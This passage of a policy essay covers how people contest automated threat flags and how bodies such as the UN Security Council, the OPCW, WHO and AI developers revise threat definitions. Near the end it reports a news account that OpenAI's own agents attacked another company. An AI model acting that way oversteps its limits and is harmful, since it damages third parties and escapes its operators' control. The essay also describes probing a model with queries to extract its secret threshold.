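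Cases involving wrong data are simpler. For example, the bank may have merged the customer's file with that of someone with the same name. If she proves this, and the software clears her once staff enter the correct data, the bank can hardly refuse to clear her too without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to run a limited number of "what-if" queries to see whether a correction would change the result.

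A customer can also present a fact the model did not use. Someone flagged for sending money to a war zone might produce a hospital's invoice for her mother's operation. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra information perfectly will, on average, make no more mistakes than before. But real reviewers use it imperfectly, and invoices are easy to forge.

The argument also assumes that the person and the institution both want the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate in those cases. In threat screening, the reviewer always has to consider that the person may be an adversary, because someone who is financing terrorism also wants the payment released.

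### Why explanations seldom provide that evidence

Much research on opaque software has tried to explain its decisions. The best-known kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, a bank might tell a customer, "your payment would have gone through if it had been under £900". This does not show that the bank was wrong to flag her, even if treating £899 and £901 differently seems absurd to her, because any threshold separates similar cases.

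Freiesleben and colleagues show that two other popular techniques have the same weakness. LIME estimates how each piece of data pushes the result up or down in similar cases, and Anchors looks for conditions enough to determine the result. Even if a customer rightly finds the explanation implausible, that proves at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like hers, as most models do.

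Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are slightly more optimistic because they require less of counterfactuals. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A counterfactual can trigger a review if it involves something the institution is not allowed to consider, as when a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white.

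Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true at once, and an institution can choose the ones that hide its mistakes. The applicant may also need to check combinations of factors, since software might accept white women and black men but reject black women. With ten forbidden yes-or-no factors, there are 1,023 combinations.

Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded her debts or income incorrectly. An explanation will reveal the error only if it happens to mention her debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the file would be a much easier way to find it.

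Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test their suspicions with a limited number of queries, helped by a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. This seems right for decisions about loans or jobs, though it costs more than an automatic explanation. It is riskier for threat screening, where some people would be asking in order to learn how to get past the software.

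### Rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, allows fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

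The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the decision was made, and suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

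Freiesleben and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations inadequate. They argue that the GDPR already supports access to better evidence, because it lets people express their view and requires organizations to correct inaccurate data. Under their interpretation, a person could also run what-if queries and learn how much equally good models disagree. This interpretation goes well beyond what the Court has required so far.

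The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", so their reach depends on how the regulator and the courts interpret that phrase. The regulator issued draft guidance in 2026.

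Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a narrower right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that harmed their interests. It applies only if the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as credit scoring or certain police uses. Unlike the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human took part, but it does not give people a right to a new decision.

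These rights are weakest in national security and policing, where threat definitions matter most. The GDPR does not cover national security, and the EU's directive on police data guarantees human intervention but does not mention a right to contest decisions. British police can withhold the new safeguards when, for example, national security requires it, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is a sensible compromise because a person can correct an obvious mistake without alerting a suspect.

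### The largest record of appeals

Online platforms have the most experience with appeals against automated flags. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give its reasons, and the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, whereas the payment example has no way to challenge missed cases.

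According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in the two years to early 2026, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users who remain dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

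As with petitions to the UN Ombudsperson, users choose whether to appeal, so neither percentage is the platforms' overall error rate. The totals also mix spam, nudity and fraud with terrorism, and a platform risks little by restoring one post. A mistaken payment freeze is just as easy to undo, but releasing a payment that poses a real threat does much more harm, so a payment system could not grant appeals as readily as the platforms do. The record does show that an institution can hear tens of millions of appeals.

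### When the person wins and the system stays

Correcting a flag usually leaves the definition behind it unchanged, as with mistaken-identity complaints to the UN's Focal Point. This is reasonable when someone was flagged only because they share a name with another person, but if the criterion itself is bad, it will keep flagging other people.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined what happens when people make demands of institutions over AI. They found 87 candidate cases in a database of AI incidents, earlier academic studies and news reports, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

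The institutions tended to resist. Pi and colleagues sort the responses into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down harm, restricting who can complain and where, defending the software, keeping its workings secret, and making small or slow concessions. A false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology.

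Institutions often compensated individuals while resisting wider change. Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care, which substantially cut the hours of nearly half of recipients. The state made exceptions for some people who sued, but it resisted audits and abandoned the algorithm only after further lawsuits and a public outcry. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disability care budgets was a trade secret. People who challenged the formula won a promise of a replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully delivered it in 2026.

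Systems changed faster when the harm was obvious and the institution had an alternative ready. In 2020, within days of the results, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' exam grades and used their teachers' assessments instead. Some challenges took years but overturned the rule behind the system. German campaigners spent five years opposing police data-analysis software in the state of Hesse, and in 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law that authorized it.

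Because Pi and colleagues studied disputes that attracted public attention, their cases cannot show how often challenges succeed. Failures and corrections that drew no publicity are probably missing. The cases are better evidence of what institutions do under pressure, and they suggest that institutions will seldom adopt a new criterion after reversing a flag unless a rule requires them to reconsider the old one.

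### Carrying appeals up to the criterion

Abiri proposes several ways to connect appeals to the rules behind them. Institutions would keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, and would regularly review recurring problems. People could also petition to amend a rule. He sets no number of reversals that would make a review compulsory, so an institution could keep a thorough register without changing any rules.

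Meta has changed a threat criterion after outside review. It used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word has several meanings, and it accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase. Meta began reviewing the policy in 2020 but could not agree internally on a change, so it asked its Oversight Board, a court-like body it had set up to hear appeals. In March 2024, the Board recommended ending the blanket ban, and Meta agreed that July. But the review depended on Meta asking for it, and the Board's policy recommendations are not binding.

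A numerical trigger would remove that discretion. For example, a platform might have to reopen any category in which reviewers reverse more than 40% of appeals in a quarter, provided there were at least 50. A category with a usual reversal rate of 30% would exceed 40% by chance in about 5% of quarters with 50 appeals. With only ten appeals, the chance would be about 15%, so the rule needs a minimum number.

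A reversal rate is useless for the payment system, because nearly all its flags are wrong in every category. Suppose its daily flags come from three categories:

| Category | Flags a day | Real threats among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to known financing networks | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Unregistered money-transfer agents | 310 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Small transfers to conflict regions | 600 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

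Even the best category would have a reversal rate of about 92% if reviewers made no mistakes. The share of flags that turn out to be right is a better trigger than the reversal rate. When the designator adopts a category, it could commit to a minimum share of one real threat in every 200 flags. By the listing formula, this means treating a missed threat as 199 times as bad as a false flag.

Every quarter, an independent reviewer would check 1,000 randomly chosen flags from each category. If she found no more than one real threat in a category's sample, the designator would have to reopen that category. The rule would catch the small transfers about 99% of the time and reopen the money-transfer category by chance in about 2% of quarters. It would require about 33 reviews a day and would not depend on who appeals.

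Closing the small-transfers category would end 600 of the 1,000 false flags a day, but it would let through one more real threat every ten days, or about 37 a year. If those payments fund planned attacks, the designator might reasonably keep the category or look for a more precise one. That choice remains with the designator, but the trigger requires them to defend freezing about 6,000 payments for each threat caught, a ratio nobody would have noticed in the overall figures.

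A designator could evade the rule by merging categories. If it combined small transfers with known financing networks, more than 1% of the flags in the new category would be right, and the trigger would never operate, so the reviewer needs to approve any change to the categories. The rule would also miss a category that is accurate but unfair. The Dutch tax authority's software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims, which would have been discriminatory even if it had made the software more accurate.

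### Speed, probing and secrecy

An automated defense acts immediately, while an appeal takes days or weeks. If customers wait two weeks for an answer, about 2,800 appeals will be open at any time in the payment example. For the 800 people a day who are wrongly flagged and never appeal, the freeze could last indefinitely. One solution is to let every freeze lapse after three days unless an employee confirms it. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 42 employees working eight-hour days.

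An attacker could exploit the time limit by sending thousands of suspicious but harmless payments, so that the flag on a harmful one expires before anyone reviews it. The bank would need to review the most dangerous flags first and extend the limit during a surge. The appeal channel also needs protection from abuse. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones.

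Some defenses cannot wait even a few minutes. Antivirus software usually quarantines a suspicious file instead of deleting it, so the user can restore it. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus, and computers around the world stopped working properly before anyone could object. An appeal would come too late against a defense that destroys its target, such as Drexler's proposed active shield. People would have to contest its criterion for a threat, and designers would have to test it on a small scale, before anyone switched the shield on.

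Attackers can also use appeals to learn how the software works. Suppose the bank flags transfers above a secret limit somewhere between £0 and £10,000. Someone allowed ten what-if queries can halve the range each time and find the limit to within about £10. Huang and Grote want to cap the number of queries, partly because people with enough answers can reconstruct a model or extract private information. But attackers can get around a cap by pooling queries from many accounts.

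In threat screening, it would be safer for case workers to run the queries and tell the customer only the outcome. Wrong data and overlooked facts are also better grounds for appeal than explanations of the model, because a customer can present a hospital invoice without knowing why the software flagged her. Showing her the file is riskier because it may reveal what investigators have been watching.

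Sometimes even the existence of a flag has to stay secret. In Britain, bank staff can commit a crime by telling a customer that they have reported a suspicion of money laundering, if this is likely to harm an investigation. The customer may know only that a payment is late. Notifying her once secrecy is no longer necessary could restore her right to appeal. Until then, someone else has to check the flag for her.

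Claims of commercial secrecy deserve less deference. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. When Idaho claimed secrecy for its formula, the claim blocked direct scrutiny, and challengers had to argue that the state had denied them a fair procedure.

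### Contestability and the causes of lock-in

An ordinary right to appeal does little to stop flags and categories from staying in place by default. In the payment example, four in five people with a false flag never appeal, and successful appeals do not change the criterion. Letting flags lapse unless they are confirmed reverses this default for individuals. A numerical trigger does the same for the category by forcing a review when results are poor, even if nobody complains. If the designator misses the review deadline, the category could lapse too.

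A person can usually win an appeal without the consent of whoever wrote the definition, so a removal veto matters little for a single flag. It matters again when a trigger sends a whole category back to the body that designated it. If the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida Committee had to agree unanimously to narrow a criterion, one member could block the change even if 99% of the resulting flags were false. The trigger should therefore suspend the category until a majority votes to restore it, at least when the feared harm is limited.

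The 43 disputes show how past investment can make an automated system hard to abandon. In São Paulo, the authorities defended the metro's facial recognition system partly by arguing that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. The British government could drop its grading algorithm quickly because teachers had already assessed the students. An organization that keeps an older method working alongside its software can more easily admit that the software's criterion is wrong.

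Automated systems can also be retrained on their own mistakes. Suppose the bank retrains its software every month and treats any flag that nobody has overturned as a confirmed threat. About 820 false flags a day would enter the training data alongside fewer than ten real ones, so about 99% of the "threats" in the data would be harmless. The software would then flag more payments like them. A flag should count as confirmed only after someone has investigated it.

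Appeals provide more evidence about false flags than any of the other procedures, and they provide it daily. Missed threats go undetected without planted tests. Freezing a payment also loses some evidence, because the bank never learns what the recipient would have done with the money. Investigators could release a few low-risk payments and follow them, as police sometimes do with drug shipments, but only if they can still stop the money before anyone spends it.

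## Plural and rotating drafting bodies

When a trigger or a court sends a criterion back for revision, the result depends on who revises it. If the people who wrote it also revise it, they will probably defend the same assumptions.

There are three ways to spread drafting more widely. A plural body has many drafters at once, so no single view determines the text. A rotating body replaces its drafters on a schedule. With competing lists, several bodies each keep their own definition, and users choose which to follow or how to combine them. The UN Security Council combines all three, since it has fifteen members, replaces five of them every year, and keeps sanctions lists that overlap with American, European and British ones.

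### What nine judges can add

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. Suppose nine people vote on whether an organization belongs on a threat list, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least five are right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. The sum is about 73%. With 101 such judges it would be about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because all of them are frightened by a recent attack, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, and a single judge would do better.

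Independence matters as much as numbers:

| Nine judges, each right 60% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently | 73% |
| Shared training gives them all the same answer in half of cases | 67% |
| Three groups of three, each group relying on one source | 65% |
| All rely on one source and read it the same way | 60% |

In the third row, six of the nine judges add nothing, because three independent judges would also reach 65%.

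A shared file also limits what a larger body can achieve. Suppose the file misleads in one case in five, and each judge is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 20% when it misleads. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. Nine judges do almost as well as before, at 72%, but 101 judges reach only about 80%, because most of them are wrong whenever the file misleads. A committee whose members all depend on the same two intelligence services therefore gains more from one member with a separate source than from ten more readers of the same reports.

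The theorem also assumes majority voting. Suppose each of the nine would vote for a justified change 60% of the time and for an unjustified one 40% of the time:

| Votes needed | Justified change passes | Unjustified change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 73% | 27% |
| Six of nine | 48% | 10% |
| All nine | 1% | 0.03% |

A large body that works by consensus can be less able to correct itself than a single official, because requiring unanimity blocks nearly every change, good or bad.

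### Drafters leave, but the text stays

If members serve equal, staggered terms of T years and cannot be reappointed, the share of the original drafters left after t years is

1 − t/T

until it reaches zero at T. With six-year terms, two-thirds remain after two years and none after six.

The text of a threat definition can last much longer than its drafters' terms. Suppose a rotating body rewrites a random 5% of the clauses each year. After six years, when every original drafter has gone, about 74% of the clauses are still as they wrote them. New members start from the existing text, and whoever wants to change a sentence has to persuade the others. New members also rely on permanent staff, who keep the files, prepare the options and remember why earlier proposals failed. A member with a two-year term may need most of the first year to learn enough to disagree with the staff.

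The Security Council's ten elected members serve two-year terms, with five replaced each year. The other five members are permanent. According to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*, the General Assembly elected five new members on 3 June 2026 for terms starting in January 2027, while vetoes by permanent members kept the Council paralysed.

The definition of "associated with" in the ISIL and Al-Qaida criterion has kept most of its wording since a resolution of July 2005, although more than ninety elected terms on the Security Council began between that resolution and the one of June 2024. Diplomats like to reuse language the Council has already accepted, because any member may make new demands once a phrase is reopened.

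The permanent members also write most first drafts. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the "penholders" on the vast majority of country-specific issues, according to Security Council Report (2026). They often agreed a draft with China and Russia before showing it to the elected members, who could then change it only by reopening a bargain among the five. Elected members usually chair the sanctions committees, but the chair is seldom the penholder for the same country (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2023), so the person who sees how a definition works in practice rarely rewrites it.

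Elected members have tried to change this. Germany shared the pen with the United Kingdom on the Libya and Sudan sanctions in 2019 and 2020. The International Peace Institute's *Lessons from E10 Engagement* (2022) reports that others have taken over a file and then "passed the baton" to a newly elected member. This gives short-term members some of the continuity that permanent ones have. Elected members have less control over who chairs the committees. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's working methods, records that objections from permanent members helped delay the 2025 appointments until the end of May. The elected and incoming members called the 2026 delay the longest in the Council's history, according to The National.

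### Chemical weapons, 1997 to 2020

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, broadly defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to harm people or animals. It also has a narrower list, divided into three schedules, of chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection.

Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can propose a change to the schedules. The head of the treaty organization, the OPCW, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the organization's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. All member states then have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands. A single objection sends the question to the next annual conference of all members. If the conference fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote, so a lone objector can delay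 a change but not block it.

Nobody changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules for more than twenty years. Kelle (2022) explains why in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Reports had long described a group of Soviet nerve agents called novichoks. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted one another and nobody could verify them. Novichoks reached the agenda only after someone used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018.

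The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, submitted its own proposals in November. The Western draft described two broad families of chemicals, covering some 300 billion possible molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants. The Russian draft mostly named specific compounds or small groups. Russia complained that the broad families might include substances of low toxicity. The organization evaluated Russia's five groups and found that one did not meet the treaty's test for inclusion.

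The Executive Council approved the first draft in January 2019 and rejected the second in February. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, so both drafts went to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed group, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals. The members also affirmed that they should review and update the schedules as needed (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019).

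Rival drafters helped here, because the final text contains chemicals that the Western draft left out, and one state's objection could not block its adoption. But the process took 21 months from the attack to the vote. Any member could have started it at any time in the previous two decades, and the Executive Council's membership had turned over repeatedly. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports that members were due to elect 21 states for two-year terms in November 2026. Many states with large chemical industries win re-election, so the Council changes less than the rotation formula suggests.

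Less than eleven weeks after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. It combined features of two of the new entries but was not on the list. The Convention still prohibited its use, because the general criterion depends on the user's purpose, not the chemical's name. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and recommends that member states reaffirm the criterion. A broad criterion is safer here than in the 2001 authorization for military force, because the Convention does not let one member state decide alone who has broken it and then act against them.

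### Committees for health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among almost all countries, once required governments to report a short list of diseases. By 1981 the list contained only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not include SARS when that disease began to spread in 2002. A revision adopted in 2005 replaced the list with a general test of whether an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response.

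The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) applies that test with advice from an emergency committee. He chooses its members from a standing roster of experts, usually selecting a new group for each event. The committee's advice does not bind him. Recommendations to governments expire after three months unless he renews them, so the committee normally meets again within that time.

WHO declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2025 and ended seven of them, after a median of just under thirteen months. The eighth, polio, was declared in May 2014 and was still in force at the end of 2025, after more than forty committee meetings. It took about 25 years for half the organizations on the original American list of terrorist organizations to be removed.

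The drafting arrangements explain only part of that difference. Epidemics leave visible evidence when they fade, and few health officials fear that an apparent decline is a deception. The committees also did not decide every case. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an mpox emergency and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. He may have been right, since mpox was spreading quickly in countries that had never had a large outbreak, and the nine opponents' judgments were not independent because they worked in the same field and read the same WHO briefings.

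### Revising AI rules in law

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, only new legislation can change the list of banned practices, but the European Commission can itself change the list of high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants. It can add a use only in an area the Act already covers, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall. These changes take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments block them within three months. The Commission must also consider every year whether either list needs amending.

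The first additions to the banned list came through legislation. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an "omnibus" of amendments that contained no new bans. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of real people, and lawmakers added two prohibitions to the text. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 24 July 2026 as the publication date and 2 December 2026 as the date the bans start to apply.

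One ban covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a provider breaks the rule only if such output is the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. Because several institutions had to agree on the text, one of them could supply what the first drafter had left out. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the same law also postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Reopening a definition also gives an opportunity to those who want to weaken or delay it.

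California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires a regular review of three definitions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient and sets no end date. The definitions determine who must obey the law, using figures such as 10^26 computing operations in training and $500 million in annual revenue.

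The annual review does not cover the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The review can keep the right companies under the law as computers get cheaper, but nobody has a duty to ask whether the law describes the right dangers. The legislature can also ignore the review's recommendations.

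### Companies that write their own categories

AI developers publish documents that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Each developer drafts its own definitions, applies them, and sells the products they restrict. SB 53 requires large developers to review these documents at least once a year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

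OpenAI has revised its risk categories more than once. The December 2023 test version of its Preparedness Framework tracked four: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI also planned a process for finding "unknown unknowns", dangers it had not yet thought of. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

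Under new criteria, OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-level solutions. The company still prohibited using its products for influence operations.

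Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the reason for dropping persuasion unconvincing. In the LessWrong version of the essay, he argued that future AI persuasion might be neither ordinary nor reversible. He also thought that waiting until an unknown danger becomes known defeats the purpose of having a category for it.

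This last objection is the strongest, because the criteria were new. A test that requires a risk to be measurable excludes any risk nobody has yet learned to measure, so the definition makes a lack of evidence grounds for exclusion. OpenAI might reply that a company cannot set thresholds for something it cannot measure. That is a fair point about thresholds, but it is not a reason to stop looking for such risks.

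OpenAI's decision removed persuasion from one list, but the category returned in other documents as harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names the same risk. Google DeepMind, another leading developer, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. In the same update it sharpened its definitions of the most critical abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it introduced a new level for tracking abilities.

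OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to an attack on another company by OpenAI's own agents and to a model that had come close to the "critical" level for cyber abilities. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

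It is also disputed who remembers the earlier versions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies it and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Permanent staff can protect an outdated definition, but without them there may be nobody who knows why an earlier drafter thought a category was needed. In company policy, the problem is partly the opposite of lock-in, because the company a definition restrains can rewrite it within weeks.

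### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair. It studied the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of the votes supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, up to some limit in pregnancy. In the referendum of May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. One case is weak evidence, but the close match suggests that the assembly was a reasonable guide to what the wider public would accept.

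A later Irish assembly took up a threat definition in 2023, when it spent six months on drug policy. It made 36 recommendations and favored treating possession for personal use mainly as a health matter. It rejected legalizing cannabis by a single vote. A different draw of members could easily have reversed that result, so a narrow assembly vote is a reason to revisit a question rather than a public verdict.

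France's climate convention had 150 members, who sent the government 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected three proposals at once and later weakened others. The members eventually rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

In 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium created a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot, which sets the agenda for occasional citizens' assemblies and follows up on their results. Members serve for 18 months, and a third leave every six months. The regional parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. With help from a permanent secretariat, the council can return to topics that politicians would prefer to leave alone.

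Citizens' assemblies are much better suited to deciding what should count as a threat than to deciding who belongs on a list. A hundred people can debate in public whether damage to property should count as terrorism, because that is a question of values. Deciding whether a particular man sent money to ISIL depends on secret files that members chosen by lot could not read. Organizers also choose the experts and write the briefing papers, so members who are independent of each other can still all rely on the same source of information.

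### A public draft of a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on a public version of the "constitution" that guides its AI models. The constitution is a written set of principles, including which requests a model should treat as harmful. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, used an online platform called Polis, where they voted on one another's short statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

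The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements with broad support in both main groups. They removed duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles for a public constitution. They then trained one small model on it and another on the company's constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including disability, and performed about as well as the other on language and mathematics tests.

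These results show that a public draft can work technically, though nobody tested whether it was better at identifying threats. One weakness for that purpose is that the method dropped statements that divided the groups, and the hardest parts of a threat definition are usually the ones people disagree about. The company also kept control over the seed statements, the editing and the decision to use the result.

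Little of the public draft entered Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, in which about 1,000 people from several countries judged model responses, and it changed parts of its rules as a result. In both cases the public could advise, but no rule required the company to respond or to consult the public again.

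### One common list or several

Email operators have used competing blocklists, which name internet addresses that send spam, since the late 1990s. Each operator decides which lists to consult and how much weight to give them, so a list that blocks too many legitimate senders can lose its users.

Suppose there are five lists. Each one names 80% of the addresses that send spam and wrongly names 1% of the honest ones. If the lists make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how an operator combines them:

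| Operator blocks an address named by | Spammers blocked | Honest senders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen list | 80% | 1% |
| Any of the five | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| At least two of the five | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The last rule beats a single list on both counts. But if three of the five lists copy from the same source, the "at least two" rule blocks 93% of spammers and 1% of honest senders, so most of the protection against mistakes disappears.

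Antivirus companies sometimes copy one another's verdicts. In 2010 Kaspersky created 20 harmless files and deliberately labeled ten of them as malicious on a website that compares the verdicts of many antivirus programs. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the same files. Companies have a reason to copy, since a missed virus embarrasses them more than a false alarm.

Users can also keep consulting a list after its maker has abandoned it. ORDB, a blocklist of badly configured mail servers, shut down in December 2006, but many administrators never removed it from their software. In March 2008 it began returning every address as listed, and mail servers still using it rejected legitimate messages until someone noticed the cause.

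Sanctions lists overlap in a similar way, but most international banks use the "any of the five" rule, because a bank that misses one government's entry can face a large fine. Having several lists then increases the number of people wrongly blocked and makes mistakes harder to correct. Someone on five lists who has an even chance of removal from each has about a 3% chance of getting off all of them.

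A common list gives people a single place to appeal and leaves fewer gaps for a real threat to use. If one country does not freeze a terrorist's account, the money can leave through that country, whereas an email operator that accepts a spammer's message mainly harms its own users. Separate lists therefore seem best where those who choose a list bear the consequences and can easily switch. For asset freezes, a shared list might work better, with entries expiring after a few months unless two governments support them with separate evidence.

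Overlapping treaties can also cause disputes over which one applies. In February 2026 five European governments said that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs (Lawless, in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*, describes their evidence). They reported Russia to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Russia rejected the accusation and argued that such toxins belong under the biological weapons treaty, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* explains that most toxins are also toxic chemicals and fall under both treaties, and that the biological weapons treaty has no body to verify compliance. The overlap therefore gave the five governments a place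 to bring their accusation, but it also let Russia argue that they had used the wrong treaty.

### Drafting bodies and the causes of lock-in

Adding or replacing drafters does little to stop definitions from staying in place by default, because new members have no duty to reopen what they inherit. Any state could have proposed a change to the chemical weapons schedules, but for 21 years none did, until an attack prompted one. WHO, by contrast, reviews its declared emergencies every three months, whoever is on the committee. A rotating body could combine rotation with regular review by requiring each incoming group to vote, within its first few months, to keep or amend the criterion it inherits.

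When a drafting body needs consensus, having more members makes removals easier to veto, as in the nine-member example. The chemical weapons procedure is a good compromise because an objection moves the decision to a larger body that can vote. Competing lists avoid the veto for anyone who is free to stop using a bad list.

Rotation reduces drafters' investment in the existing definition, but not that of the banks, inspectors and software makers that use it. Adopting a rewrite takes much less work if users can switch between lists in a common format, as mail operators can.

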